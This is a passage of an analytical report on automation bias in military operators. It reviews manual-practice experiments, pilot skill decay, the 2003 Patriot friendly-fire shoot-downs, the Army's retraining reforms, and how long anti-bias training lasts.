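Mouloua, one of the researchers behind the 1996 experiment, supervised Jones's work and co-wrote the paper by Stader and colleagues, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the results. But the manual spells in 2007 were only half as long as those in 1996. Jones also split 54 students evenly among six conditions, and with only nine in each could easily have missed a modest benefit.

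A broader review, *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025), is more favourable. It combined 35 studies of adaptive automation published since 2000. On measures of safety, such as detecting critical events and recovering from failures, adaptive automation had an average advantage of about 0.3 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 to 0.55. That average advantage would put the average person using it ahead of about 62% of those without it. But the review covers much more than manual practice, including software that takes work away from an overloaded operator, which is almost the opposite.

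*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (*Ergonomics*, 2013) argues that frequent switching between manual and automatic control is a problem as a long-term strategy because each handover disrupts the operator's work. An operator who takes over has to find out what the machine was doing, and may miss a new track in the meantime.

Ten minutes of manual operation might therefore improve a crew's attention for the next half hour or so, but the evidence is too weak for a commander to rely on it. A simulator session held days earlier is even less likely to keep the crew alert during a shift.

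### A skill that people had and didn't use

The experiment by Manzey and colleagues, psychologists in Berlin, shows that skill and attention do not always go together. They divided 56 students into four groups of 14, all working with the simulated life-support system. One group worked by hand throughout, and the other three each had a different decision aid. One aid only named the fault, another also listed the steps for dealing with it, and the most automated one carried out those steps once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

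All the students worked manually for the first 40 minutes. The three groups with aids then used them for three 40-minute blocks and worked manually again for a fifth. The researchers compared the first and last blocks to see how two hours of automation had affected the students' skills.

The students diagnosed faults in the last block about as accurately as in the first, and more quickly. Students whose aids had left the repair steps to them controlled the cabin's oxygen during faults considerably better than in the first block, but those with the most automated aid controlled it slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the evidence for this loss of skill weak, though the problem may be larger than a few hours in a laboratory can show.

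Just before the return to manual work, the aids gave a false diagnosis. Eighteen of the 42 students with an aid (43%) followed it, while only one of the 14 working by hand misdiagnosed the same fault. Yet in the last block, the aided groups diagnosed faults by hand as well as they had at the beginning. Most of those who followed the aid probably still had the skill to see that it was wrong but did not use it.

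They had also practised manually that same day, but this was clearly not enough to prevent the errors. Practice may still have reduced the number of errors, though no group went without it for comparison.

One result suggests that manual practice could still improve checking. For the most complicated faults, students could confirm a diagnosis only by adjusting the system and watching how it responded. Students whose aid did the repairs were more likely to skip this step than the others. They had got used to leaving the controls alone, and Manzey and colleagues suggest that this habit spread to their checking. An operator who regularly works the controls might find active checks easier.

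Students got worse only at the part of the job that the aid had done from start to finish. If the same holds for weapons crews, practice should concentrate on the tasks the software does without their involvement. For a Patriot operator that would be classifying tracks, and for an analyst it might be finding vehicles in pictures.

### What airline pilots lose

Airline pilots offer better evidence about real careers because many have spent years supervising an autopilot. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised.

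The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying. Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots may keep these skills if they stay actively engaged in supervising the automation. But the study tested only 16 pilots at a single point in time, so it can't show whether mind-wandering weakened the skills or whether pilots who found the thinking hard were more inclined to let their minds wander.

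Skill with the controls can fade too. In a 2016 study by Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Jürgen Hoermann, 126 airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who fly few approaches a month, followed the correct path less precisely than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience. The two studies are compatible, since a pilot can handle an aircraft competently and still be less precise than a colleague who lands every day.

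Aviation regulators already encourage manual flying. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert asking airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand, in training and on ordinary flights when the workload is low. The European regulator gave similar advice that year, and the FAA covered manual flying again in its 2022 guidance on managing an aircraft's flight path.

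A pilot can follow this advice and still not practise the skills that gave Casner's pilots the most trouble. Many aircraft have a flight director, which displays the pitch and bank the pilot should fly. A pilot who follows those cues is flying by hand, but the computer still works out where to go. Practising in Patriot's semi-automatic mode has the same limitation, because the computer still supplies the classification. The crew has to work without that classification to practise judgement.

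Manual skill also takes time to apply. Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) explain in *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* that people who have lost track of a situation must work out what is happening before they can take over. They describe a driving-simulator study of 69 people in which those who trusted the automation more took longer to regain manual control in an emergency. Their review left out military transport because the armed forces work under different conditions. That difference is also a reason for caution in applying the pilots' results to weapons crews.

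### Whether crews should learn by hand first

Pilots normally learn to fly without an autopilot before they rely on one. But an air-defence operator may start using the automated system in the first weeks of training and never identify an aircraft without it, and so have no manual skill to maintain. In 2006, Hawley and colleagues asked whether crews need to learn first on a less automated system, and left the question for further research.

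They give two reasons to think that crews might. First, citing Bainbridge, they say that learners on a manual system can progress from simple situations to complex ones, while an automated system often presents the whole job at once and may prevent the operator from taking part in it. Second, they cite the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software can slow learning by filtering information. A trainee who sees only the label "anti-radiation missile" may never learn what speeds and heights go with it. Klein adds that new users can become passive and reluctant to search for information themselves.

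However, manual training takes time from a course that also has to teach supervision. A trainee could become excellent at reading raw radar data and still be poor at noticing when the computer's interpretation is wrong. The Berlin students learned to work manually first, but many still followed the false diagnosis.

That experiment can't settle the question, because nobody learned in the opposite order. An army could compare the two orders by randomly assigning trainees to start with or without the software and giving both groups the same total hours. Both groups would then judge the same tracks with the computer's labels showing, some of them wrong. The researchers would count how many wrong labels and how many right ones each group rejected. A separate test without labels would show whether starting manually had made trainees better at judging tracks on their own.

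Until someone runs such a trial, a short introduction to manual operation seems a reasonable bet. Trainees need enough of it to recognise the main types of aircraft or vehicle from the evidence on the display, because every later lesson in checking depends on that skill. This is not a reason to make them master an obsolete console.

### Rotation in a simulator

Once crews have the skill, a simulator lets them alternate between manual and automated work without leaving real airspace undefended. A 90-minute exercise could begin with 30 minutes of normal automated operation. The instructor would then hide the classifications for 20 minutes, and the crew would identify each track from the remaining data. For the last 40 minutes, the instructor would restore the classifications, with a few of them wrong.

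This arrangement would exercise the skill and test whether manual practice affects what crews do when the software is back on. The instructor would compare these crews with others that had the labels throughout. If manual practice helped only while it lasted, as in Jones's experiment, both groups would follow wrong labels equally often at the end. The practice would still have maintained the crews' skill, but the instructor would know that they also needed a verification drill.

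Hiding the software's label is better practice for judging a classification than switching off the whole system. An operator without a working radar display practises coping with a breakdown, which is useful but a different skill. Instructors can hide a different part of the software's work in each exercise, such as the ranking of threats or the choice of weapon, so that operators regularly practise every function.

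Scheduling practice without the automation is simpler than waiting until an operator performs badly. In a simulator, the instructor knows which labels are wrong and can count the ones a crew misses, but there is no such record of the system's mistakes on duty. Johnson also found that switching between automated and manual work in response to poor performance brought the smallest and least consistent gains.

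Operators also need feedback on their practice. Without it, those who misidentify aircraft can keep repeating the same mistakes. Hawley and colleagues observed that much training in air-defence units resembled free play, in which crews ran through a scenario without close supervision. They also warn that a scenario loses its value after about three uses with the same trainees, who come to recognise it. Recorded tracks from real airspace could supply more variety than a handful of written scenarios, provided someone has established what each aircraft was.

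Manual practice might prepare operators for new failures better than practising staged failures does. Bainbridge recognised that instructors can't simulate faults that nobody has foreseen, but an operator who can identify a jet from its speed, height and route can do so however the software fails. The Berlin results show, though, that the operator also has to be paying attention.

There is little evidence on whether rotation preserves skill over a career. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* lists maintaining skills among the benefits of adaptive automation and cites a group of studies that includes the 1996 experiment. That experiment lasted 90 minutes and measured how well people noticed failures. Johnson found no study that measured long-term retention of skill, but did find two that had people work manually after using adaptive automation. In one, their skill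 was no different from that of people who had used fixed automation, and in the other it may have declined slightly.

### Missiles that arrive too fast

Ballistic missile defence is a hard case for manual practice because a crew can't do the whole job by hand at combat speed. Suppose 30 missiles arrive over three minutes. If an operator needs 30 seconds to identify each one from the raw data, they can identify six in that time. Practising until each takes 15 seconds would raise the number to 12 and still leave 18 unidentified.

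Bainbridge wrote of automated systems in general that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task", and this is true of a crew monitoring a full salvo. More manual practice won't enable the crew to check every track, so a commander can't count on those checks as a safeguard.

Crews can still practise the decisions that come before the salvo. Someone has to judge whether an attack is likely, whether friendly aircraft are nearby and whether to put the system in automatic mode. The crew also has to decide when to turn automatic mode off, which may matter just as much because the next track after a salvo could be a returning friendly jet. People at least sometimes have time to make these judgements themselves, and the computer's classification of a single track doesn't settle them.

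A simulator can also replay an attack at a quarter of its real speed with the labels hidden. The crew would learn what a ballistic missile looks like on the display and how an aircraft differs, for example in its path and height. At full speed they might then notice the one track that doesn't fit. It isn't known whether slow practice carries over, so instructors should test crews at full speed before relying on it. If crews can't pick out the odd track in time, friendly aircraft need other protection, such as routes that keep them away or a rule limiting when the crew may use automatic mode.

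Crews have more opportunity to practise during quiet hours. A Patriot crew on an ordinary watch sees airliners and friendly aircraft that it does not intend to shoot at. One operator could identify some of these on a training display with the labels hidden, while colleagues watched the live system as usual. A misidentification would do no harm, and the operator could check the answer against the flight plan afterwards. Such practice would prepare crews much better to avoid the error that killed the two men in the Tornado than to handle a missile salvo.

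### More data than anyone can read

The volume of data is often the obstacle to practising without targeting software. If the 20 people who now do a corps's targeting with Maven worked by hand at the 2003 rate, they would get through about 1% of it. An analyst can practise identifying vehicles in a small set of pictures, but can't repeat the software's search of a whole region by hand.

The small set is enough to maintain one important skill, which is judging whether a vehicle that the software nominates as a missile launcher really is one. The analyst has only that vehicle to judge, however many pictures the software searched to find it. Regular practice on unlabelled pictures, including some of ordinary lorries, would help the analyst avoid commission errors, in which an operator accepts a wrong nomination.

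Omission errors are much harder to catch. Suppose the software searches 100,000 pictures and misses 40 launchers, each in a different picture. An analyst who searches 500 of those pictures at random has only about an 18% chance of seeing any of the missed launchers. Manual searching on this scale keeps the analyst in practice, but it is a poor way to discover what the software overlooks. Instructors would do better to use training sets with known launchers, and the unit could aim some of its live searches at places where other intelligence suggests a launcher should be.

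Practice without the automation can't preserve a skill that analysts never had, and some software reaches conclusions that analysts have never reached by hand. It might nominate a building as a target because of a pattern across thousands of phone records, vehicle movements and radio signals. An analyst might be able to trace a few of those records, but that wouldn't show whether the pattern distinguishes a headquarters from a busy clinic.

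The analyst can instead practise building a case for or against the target from evidence that the software did not use, such as recent images of the entrance or a report from someone who knows the street. This takes far longer than approving a nomination. If no such evidence exists, or there is no time to collect it, the analyst's approval adds very little to the software's conclusion, however much the analyst has practised.

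## How the US Army retrained Patriot crews after 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. The Army then tried to train its crews not to trust the system too much. This is the best-documented attempt of its kind, but much of the public record comes from John Hawley, who worked on the Army Research Laboratory's study of the shoot-downs and then on the reforms that followed. He was therefore judging changes he had recommended.

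Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign. Nine were successful engagements of ballistic missiles, and the other two were against friendly aircraft. Mistakes therefore made up 18% of the engagements, though with so few engagements the long-run rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The figure also leaves out friendly aircraft that crews saw and did not shoot at.

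### Ten seconds to judge a Tornado

Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the rules let a battery fire at such a missile in self-defence. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide and chose to fire.

Hawley does not say whether the crew could see the track's speed and height or a list of planned flights, and the Army's inquiry reports are classified. Ten seconds might be enough to read one or two values, but it is far too short for the reasoning that Cohen and colleagues taught naval officers.

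However, the crew could have known beforehand that the label might be wrong, because several operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks. The developers did not fully fix the problem in later software, and neither training nor the crews' written procedures included the test results. Crews still believed that the system would not confuse an aircraft with a missile.

### An order to get ready

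After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look at any target before firing again. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that the system could select a target but not fire at it. This was dangerous because returning a launcher to ready would fire a missile if the system already had a target.

Hawley describes how this led to the second shoot-down:

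1. Electromagnetic interference created a false track on the radar, which Patriot reported as a ballistic missile.
2. The tactical director, who coordinated several batteries from battalion level, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted them to prepare.
3. The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.
4. Near the expected target, the Patriot missile turned on its own seeker. It found no ballistic missile, but it did find the F/A-18.

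Hawley's 2007 report gives a simpler account, in which Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the fuller account, the aircraft was just in the wrong place.

The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He probably believed the missile on his screen was real, so over-trust may have played a part. But he had not decided to shoot, so training him to doubt classifications would have helped only if it had led him to withhold the order. He could also have asked which mode the batteries were in.

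The Army's board of inquiry recommended a formal reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence after the launch to abort the missile. Hawley thinks the reprimand was unwarranted and calls the board's reasoning hindsight bias.

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| System's error | Labelled a jet as an anti-radiation missile | Reported a ballistic missile that did not exist |
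| Human action | Accepted the label and fired | Ordered launchers to ready without intending to fire |
| Command arrangement | Battery could fire in self-defence | Launchers on standby, system still in automatic mode |
| Most relevant lesson | When the label tends to be wrong and how to check it | What each order does in each mode |

Only the Tornado shoot-down is a fairly clear case of over-trust, though the crew had very little time. Even a fully effective course against automation bias might therefore not have prevented the second shoot-down.

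### Trusting the system without question

In 2004 Major General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to find out how the air-defence branch had got into this position. He worried about what he called an "absolute trust in automation" among operators. The study became known as the Patriot Vigilance project. Its staff spent the summer and autumn reading the inquiry's documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train, and reported to Vane that October.

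Hawley traces the problem to the 1991 Gulf War, after which the Army was very pleased with Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles. He describes a culture of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question," and the crews in 2003 acted as the Army had taught them. The Army had also cut training after the 1991 war and put less experienced people in the crews.

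The Army's inquiry criticised the training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. Units taught crews to fight an air battle much as they taught them to set up the equipment, as a routine to master. An instructor could certify a crew that performed every step correctly but did not understand what was happening in the air. The inquiry called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

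A month after Hawley's team reported, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reached similar conclusions. It recommended giving operators more control over engagements and training them on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises."

These three diagnoses agree, but they are not independent, since Hawley's team worked partly from the inquiry's documents. Hawley had made much the same argument in an unpublished 1992 paper, which is stronger evidence because he wrote it 11 years before the 2003 war, without hindsight. He recalls a senior warrant officer from the inquiry saying that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. Hawley adds, though, that specialists like him are good at predicting what kinds of error people will make but poor at predicting when or how many.

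Patriot crews over-trusted the system because their own organisation had taught them not to question it, whereas the students in the Berlin experiments over-trusted their aid despite knowing that it could fail. An instructor can quickly correct a false lesson, but a crew that knows the system makes errors may still stop checking it after months without seeing an error.

### Eight months or thirty-one

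US Patriot crews qualify by passing a series of gunnery tables, which are increasingly difficult sets of tasks and simulated air battles. Table VIII is the entry standard for a working crew. *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews and Command and Control Teams* (Hawley and Mares, 2007) reports that people in the field often called it a "learners permit" in interviews for the Vigilance project. A crew at this level could handle situations that were what they seemed, but might struggle with ambiguous ones.

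One battalion expected new soldiers to pass the basic tables within 90 days of arriving, Table VIII within 180 and the most advanced table within 270. Hawley and Mares praise the programme's structure but think 270 days is too short. They cite an estimate by the psychologist Donald Norman that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work.

Hawley and colleagues compared the US preparation with that for two similar jobs. A tactical control officer is in charge of a Patriot battery's control station and works alongside a tactical control assistant.

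| Job | Time to qualify | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| US tactical control officer | About 8 months | About 4 months of Patriot courses, then as little as 4 on the job |
| US tactical control assistant | About 9 months | A 19-week course, then as little as 4 months on the job |
| Israeli tactical control officer | At least 31 months | Courses alternating with service in a unit, starting as an assistant |
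| US en route air traffic controller | 28–40 months | 4 months at an academy, then 2–3 years as an apprentice |

The gap between the two armies is partly due to what each total includes. The 31 months include a three-month basic course for officers and at least 16 months of service in a unit between courses. An Israeli soldier can become a fully qualified assistant in as little as ten months, barely longer than an American takes.

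Israeli assistants take six months of courses devoted entirely to fighting the air battle. The course for American assistants spends more than half of its 19 weeks on maintenance, which leaves just over two months at most for the air battle. Israel also puts three officers in the control station during alerts. Its operators take regular practical exams, and anyone who fails is automatically taken off alert duty.

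The US Army asked for much less preparation than organisations with similar jobs, but Hawley and colleagues compare preparation times rather than error rates, so their figures can't show how many mistakes another year would prevent. They don't claim that either benchmark is the right length. More experience could even make operators more complacent.

Still, extra time would let instructors add what an eight-month programme has to leave out, such as unfamiliar scenarios and a proper discussion after each one. Air traffic control trainees at the academy get this kind of attention from about two instructors each, one who coaches them as they work and another who checks particular skills.

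### New scenarios and a safer switch

According to Hawley, the most important change after 2003 was that the Army accepted that Patriot is not always right. Instructors added incidents like the two shoot-downs to the training. They also taught and encouraged trainees to query the system to confirm or disprove a classification, so that they would check for the error that killed the Tornado's crew. Hawley doesn't say how long a query takes, which matters when a crew has ten seconds.

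Other changes did not depend on the operator's judgement. The Army added more oversight of firing decisions. After the second shoot-down, the Air Force took control of Patriot engagements, including shots in self-defence. This would have prevented a battery from firing at the Tornado on its own, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission. Hawley writes that the Air Force's decision in effect took Patriot out of the fight.

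The Army also replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby with a control called Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). With Weapon Safe on, Patriot can't engage a track until an operator explicitly consents, so readying a launcher no longer amounts to an order to fire. This guards against the F/A-18 error more reliably than a lesson about modes, which a tactical director could forget again.

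Hawley and colleagues had warned in 2006 that adding copies of the 2003 incidents to training would not be enough. Once an abnormal event is in the syllabus, crews practise it until it becomes routine. They may then see it as a single fault that has been fixed, rather than as one example of many that could occur. The Berlin experiments suggest the same, since training protected students mainly against the kind of failure they had practised.

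By 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened individual or unit training, and it had added most of the new material to older courses. Soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became really proficient at managing an air battle.

Patriot's later record in the 2003 campaign can't show whether any of this worked. Patriot units fired no more missiles after the F/A-18, because the Air Force had taken away their authority and no more ballistic missiles came. Even 11 further engagements without an error would have been weak evidence, because a true error rate of two in 11 would still produce such a run 11% of the time.

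### Simulated shoot-downs in later tests

The Army got a better opportunity to evaluate the changes in 2006, when it tested Post-Deployment Build 6, a software update meant to correct faults revealed in the war. The test also included a larger command post, similar to the combat centre of an Aegis cruiser, because the Army no longer thought that two people in a van should run an engagement.

Hawley's team watched the test unit prepare from the autumn of 2005 to the summer of 2006. The unit completed its training events, but its crews did not reach the performance goals. Hawley reports that during the test, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped tracks and lost network connections, were still "all-too-frequent". The Army's evaluators concluded that the new software demanded more of operators than the Army's training standard provided.

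After a later test, Michael Gilmore, the Pentagon's director of operational testing, also said that operating Patriot took more expertise than Army training required, Armed Forces Journal reports. In 2017 Hawley wrote that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software. They were most common when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not seen or specifically trained for.

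The retraining therefore did not eliminate the errors, but it may have made them less frequent. To find out, the Army would need to know how many wrong classifications crews faced and how many they accepted, both before and after the changes. Hawley does not give these figures or describe a comparison group of crews who had the old training and faced the same events.

The 2006 test would have been hard to interpret even with those figures, because it introduced both new software and a new command post. Hawley points out that when crews are badly prepared, nobody can tell whether a poor result is due to them or to the system. Test planners also rewrote events to work around the crews' weaknesses, which probably made the results look better.

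The errors in unscripted events are consistent with the warning about training on copies of past incidents, but even well-trained crews would probably make more mistakes in unfamiliar situations. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar events to two groups of crews, one trained on copies of the 2003 incidents and the other on a wide range of failures.

Such a test should also count the real threats that each group failed to engage, because new friendly-fire scenarios and more oversight could make crews slower to fire at a real missile. Hawley reports no rate for these failures either. Graves, Blankenbeckler and Stallings (2017), in *Enhancing Fire Control Decision-Making with the Patriot Cognitive Skills Trainer*, argue that letting one weapon of mass destruction through could do far more harm than a fratricide. They add that recent US combat includes no such mistake, so scenarios copied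 from past incidents would not prepare crews for it.

### A demonstration without a follow-up

Hawley's team spent five years after its first report trying to get its recommendations adopted. Part of the problem was that crews often arrived at the Army's advanced training facility unprepared, so the staff had to teach them the basics first. The team and the Air Defense School therefore built a demonstration course for the middle stage of training. It used deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific weaknesses under an expert who gives immediate feedback.

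Soldiers from an operational Patriot unit took the course. Armed Forces Journal reports that the training performed well and was well received, but gives no numbers. Units could then acquire the training equipment used in the demonstration, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the most important part.

One reason was that nobody was required to fix a training problem. When a test reveals a fault in equipment, the programme manager has to produce a "get well" plan, and an independent evaluator monitors it. The evaluator of the 2006 test believed he had no authority to demand a similar plan from the commands responsible for training. According to Hawley, the request to release the new software mostly did not address the training problems.

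Another reason was that crews did not stay together. Soldiers need several years to become even solidly competent on a system like Patriot, but two wars and ordinary reassignments kept moving them between jobs. A unit could therefore lose the people it had trained, even if its course was excellent.

The Army never adopted most of the training that Hawley's team recommended, so the Patriot case is a poor test of that training. It is better evidence of what happens when an army adds a few scenarios to an existing course and leaves the rest of the system largely unchanged.

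### Patriot training a decade later

Graves and colleagues studied Patriot training again from 2014 to 2016. They interviewed 25 trainers and leaders at the Air Defense School and 30 in operational units, and watched two battalions prepare for missions overseas. They found that most of the training was still about procedures.

The battalions fought three or four simulated air battles a day, each lasting 20 to 45 minutes. Evaluators added unexpected events, as the Defense Science Board had recommended, but apart from setting priorities, crews faced a real decision in only about half the battles. When a crew did badly, instructors reran the same scenario or a close variation. The crew tended to repeat the steps it had used before, and it could pass on the second attempt without understanding its first mistake.

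Some crews still lacked experience. Graves and colleagues saw a private regularly working as a tactical control assistant, a job normally held by a sergeant. Many of the soldiers who trained others in their battery did so as an extra duty and had little or no preparation for teaching.

The researchers then developed a desktop program to give crews more practice making decisions. It showed snapshots of an invented air battle and asked users what they would do and which facts mattered most. It compared their answers with those of Patriot experts. Twenty soldiers at Fort Bragg tried it for an average of two hours and 13 minutes. None was a commissioned officer, although lieutenants usually make the firing decisions.

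Before they began, the 20 soldiers described how often their earlier training had required them to analyse information to counter wrong classifications, the kind of error behind the first shoot-down. Six said always, eight said often and three said occasionally. The other three said never, more than a decade after the shoot-downs.

After the session, the soldiers rated their skills as they had been before it and as they were now. The ratings rose significantly in six of 11 areas, including setting priorities and anticipating what hostile aircraft would do. The average rating for dealing with wrong classifications rose from 3.7 to 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 7, just short of statistical significance.

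These ratings are weak evidence that the program works. People who have just spent two hours on a course may feel they have improved even if they haven't, and the researchers had no comparison group. The soldiers' scores in the program don't show whether it works either, because the problems got harder as the scores fell from 76% on the easiest module to between 42% and 53% on the three hardest.

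Patriot soldiers did not see automation bias as a leading problem. In *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*, Drzymala, Graves and colleagues (2019) asked 29 operators, trainers and evaluators to rank eight problems by how badly each could harm a mission, with 8 being the most harmful. An incomplete understanding of how the system works ranked first, with an average of 6.9, and automation bias ranked seventh, with 3.0.

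The Army's reforms may have made automation bias less of a problem by then. But people who have stopped checking a system often don't notice that they have, so crews that still had the problem would probably rank it low too. Warrant officers, who are Patriot's technical specialists, were more worried about automation bias than other soldiers. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people who know the system better may be more aware of the risk, although the groups were too small to test this.

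The problem the soldiers ranked first may also contribute to the one they ranked seventh. The crew that shot down the Tornado had not learned that Patriot could mislabel aircraft, and they accepted a wrong label.

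## How long the effects last

A soldier who learned in March to check the computer's labels may have stopped checking by September for either of two reasons. The soldier may have forgotten the lesson from lack of use, or may remember it but no longer act on it because the system has been right several hundred times since.

Forgetting depends on how long ago the training was, while overwriting depends on what the operator has seen since. An operator who spends six months at a desk has time to forget the lesson but sees no correct labels to overwrite it. An operator who goes straight to a busy battery could overwrite the lesson within days and still be able to recite it. Repeating the course should help the operator returning from the desk. The operator at the battery needs to see more failures, or to understand why a run of correct labels in quiet conditions is weak evidence about the next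 label in battle.

An army could find out which problem is larger by training a group of soldiers, then having half of them work with a reliable system for a month while the rest stay away from it. If only the soldiers who had used the system then followed a wrong label, overwriting would be the main cause. Nobody seems to have run this comparison.

### A test one week later

The longest gap between exposing people to automation failures and testing the effects appears to be one week, in a 2016 experiment. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours on a simulated industrial process with automation that detected and diagnosed faults. For one group, it did both correctly every time. For another, it detected the faults but was prone to misdiagnose them, and for the third it was prone to miss them. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test in which the automation misdiagnosed one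 fault and missed another.

The automation's false diagnoses led to many more errors than its misses did. People who had trained with missed faults were especially likely to go along with a false diagnosis, possibly because their automation had never been wrong when it named a fault during training. They would then have had hours of evidence that its diagnoses were sound.

The three kinds of training had produced different levels of trust, but these differences disappeared during the test. This suggests that they lasted through the week and that new experience, rather than forgetting, removed them. The evidence is only suggestive, because everyone met the same failures in the test, and the groups could have converged because the most trusting people lost trust.

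The experiment can't show how much protection faded during the week, because nobody took a test at the end of the training. If trained and untrained people make equally many errors after a week, the training may never have worked, or its effect may have worn off. If trained people still do better, some of the effect has lasted, but its original size remains unknown. Practice on missed faults probably gave little protection to begin with, since Bahner and colleagues had already found that it did not protect students against false diagnoses.

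Adding an immediate test would create a new problem, because a wrong diagnosis in the test would itself expose participants to a failure. Researchers could avoid this by testing half of each group straight after training and the other half later. With 45 people in three groups, that would have left seven or eight in each half, so the experiment would have needed many more people.

### Twenty correct diagnoses

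The 2010 Berlin experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues tracked trust and checking more closely, though only within one session. Among the 44 students who worked with the aid for two hours, those who got a false diagnosis at the start needed about 20 correct ones to regain their trust in it. Half an hour after the failure, their trust was still low, although the aid had got the next five diagnoses right. Their trust rose slowly over the next ten correct diagnoses, but did not reach the level of students who had not yet seen the aid fail. A second false diagnosis at the end lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

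Other experiments have found the same imbalance between failures and successes. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) traces it to a 1992 experiment by Lee and Moray. People ran a simulated pasteurisation plant for 50 trials over three days, and a pump malfunctioned on trials 26 and 40.

A Patriot operator watching busy airspace could see 20 correct labels in an hour, so if checking rose and fell with trust, a staged failure might do no good beyond the first day. In Berlin, checking did not follow trust in this way. The students who had seen an early failure kept checking more than the others for the full two hours. They may have formed a habit that no longer depended on how they felt about the aid. But two hours and 20 correct diagnoses are a mild test of a habit that has to last through months and thousands of labels.

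### When checking stops paying

An invented example shows how overwriting could happen even to an operator who reasons perfectly. In training, a soldier sees ten labels, two of them wrong. The soldier had no idea beforehand how reliable the system was and considered every error rate from 0 to 100% equally likely (a uniform prior). The best estimate of the error rate is then (2 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 3/12, which is 25%. On duty the system gives m further labels, all correct, and the estimate becomes

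3/(12 + m)

Suppose a check takes 10 units of time and trouble, following a wrong label does harm equal to 1,000 of those units, and a check catches 80% of wrong labels. A check is worthwhile as long as the estimated error rate times 0.8 times 1,000 is more than 10, so the rate has to be above 1.25%. The estimate falls to 1.25% after 228 correct labels, at which point checking is no longer worthwhile.

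| Cost of following a wrong label | Error rate at which a check just pays | Correct labels until checking stops paying | Time at one label a minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 228 | Just under 4 hours |
| 10,000 | 0.125% | 2,388 | About 40 hours |
| 100,000 | 0.0125% | 23,988 | About 400 hours |

How long the lesson lasts is roughly proportional to the stakes. An operator who keeps in mind that a wrong label could kill an aircrew has reason to keep checking for weeks instead of hours. But the loss from each check matters just as much. If checking one track during a missile attack delays the next shot, that loss might be 1,000 instead of 10, and in the bottom row checking would again stop being worthwhile after 228 labels.

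One more wrong label, seen after the 228 correct ones, would raise the estimate to 4/241 (about 1.7%). Checking would then be worthwhile for another 79 correct labels. To keep this operator checking in the top row's conditions, an instructor would have to show them about one wrong label in every 80.

The operator in the example isn't careless. If the system errs only once in 1,000 labels, the two errors in ten made it seem far less reliable than it is, and given the costs in the top row, the operator is right to stop checking. Overwriting then produces calibrated reliance, but it becomes dangerous when the successes are misleading, which can happen in two ways.

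First, the operator may count errors as successes. An operator who has stopped checking labels no longer finds the wrong ones, and without reports from the site of the attack, each unnoticed error looks like another correct answer. The operator's estimate of the error rate therefore keeps falling, whatever the true rate is.

Second, the successes may come from easier conditions. Several hundred correct labels on airliners in peacetime are weak evidence about labels on fast jets while an enemy is jamming the radar. An operator who knows where the system is weak can judge its record separately for each condition, and so stay wary of it under jamming even after it has done well without jamming. Teaching operators about the system's weaknesses may therefore have a longer-lasting effect than staging a failure without explaining it, though no experiment seems to have compared how long the two effects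 last.

The figure of 228 doesn't predict when real operators will stop checking, because the formula gives correct and wrong labels equal weight, whereas failures affect people's trust more than successes do. The students in Berlin also kept checking after their trust had recovered.

### Training against other biases

Psychologists have followed people for longer after training against other biases. In *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021) found only 12 papers, covering 17 experiments, that retested people at least two weeks after such training. None of the experiments dealt with automation bias. Nearly all tested computer games or videos, many aimed at biases that matter in military intelligence analysis. Of the biases studied, the closest to automation bias is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports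 what one already believes. An operator may do this after reading the computer's label.

The review summarises two experiments by Morewedge and colleagues that are among the more encouraging. In the first, with 196 people, a game and a video both reduced confirmation bias and two other biases. The game worked better, both immediately and eight weeks later. The second, with 192 people, tested another game on other biases. After 12 weeks, the game and the video both still had benefits, but the game's advantage had shrunk.

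Two other results are relevant to how an army would schedule a course. In an experiment with 390 people, playing a game twice, about a week apart, reduced confirmation bias no more than playing it once when researchers tested people immediately afterwards. Eight weeks later, those who had played twice did better, a benefit that testing only on the last day would have missed. In another experiment, with 301 people, a slideshow lecture and a game each lost much of their effect within four weeks when used alone, but the combination did not.

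One comparison group watched a video unrelated to bias, and its members were less biased eight weeks later than right after the video. They had probably learned something from taking the test. An army that retested only its trained soldiers could easily mistake this kind of improvement for a lasting effect of training.

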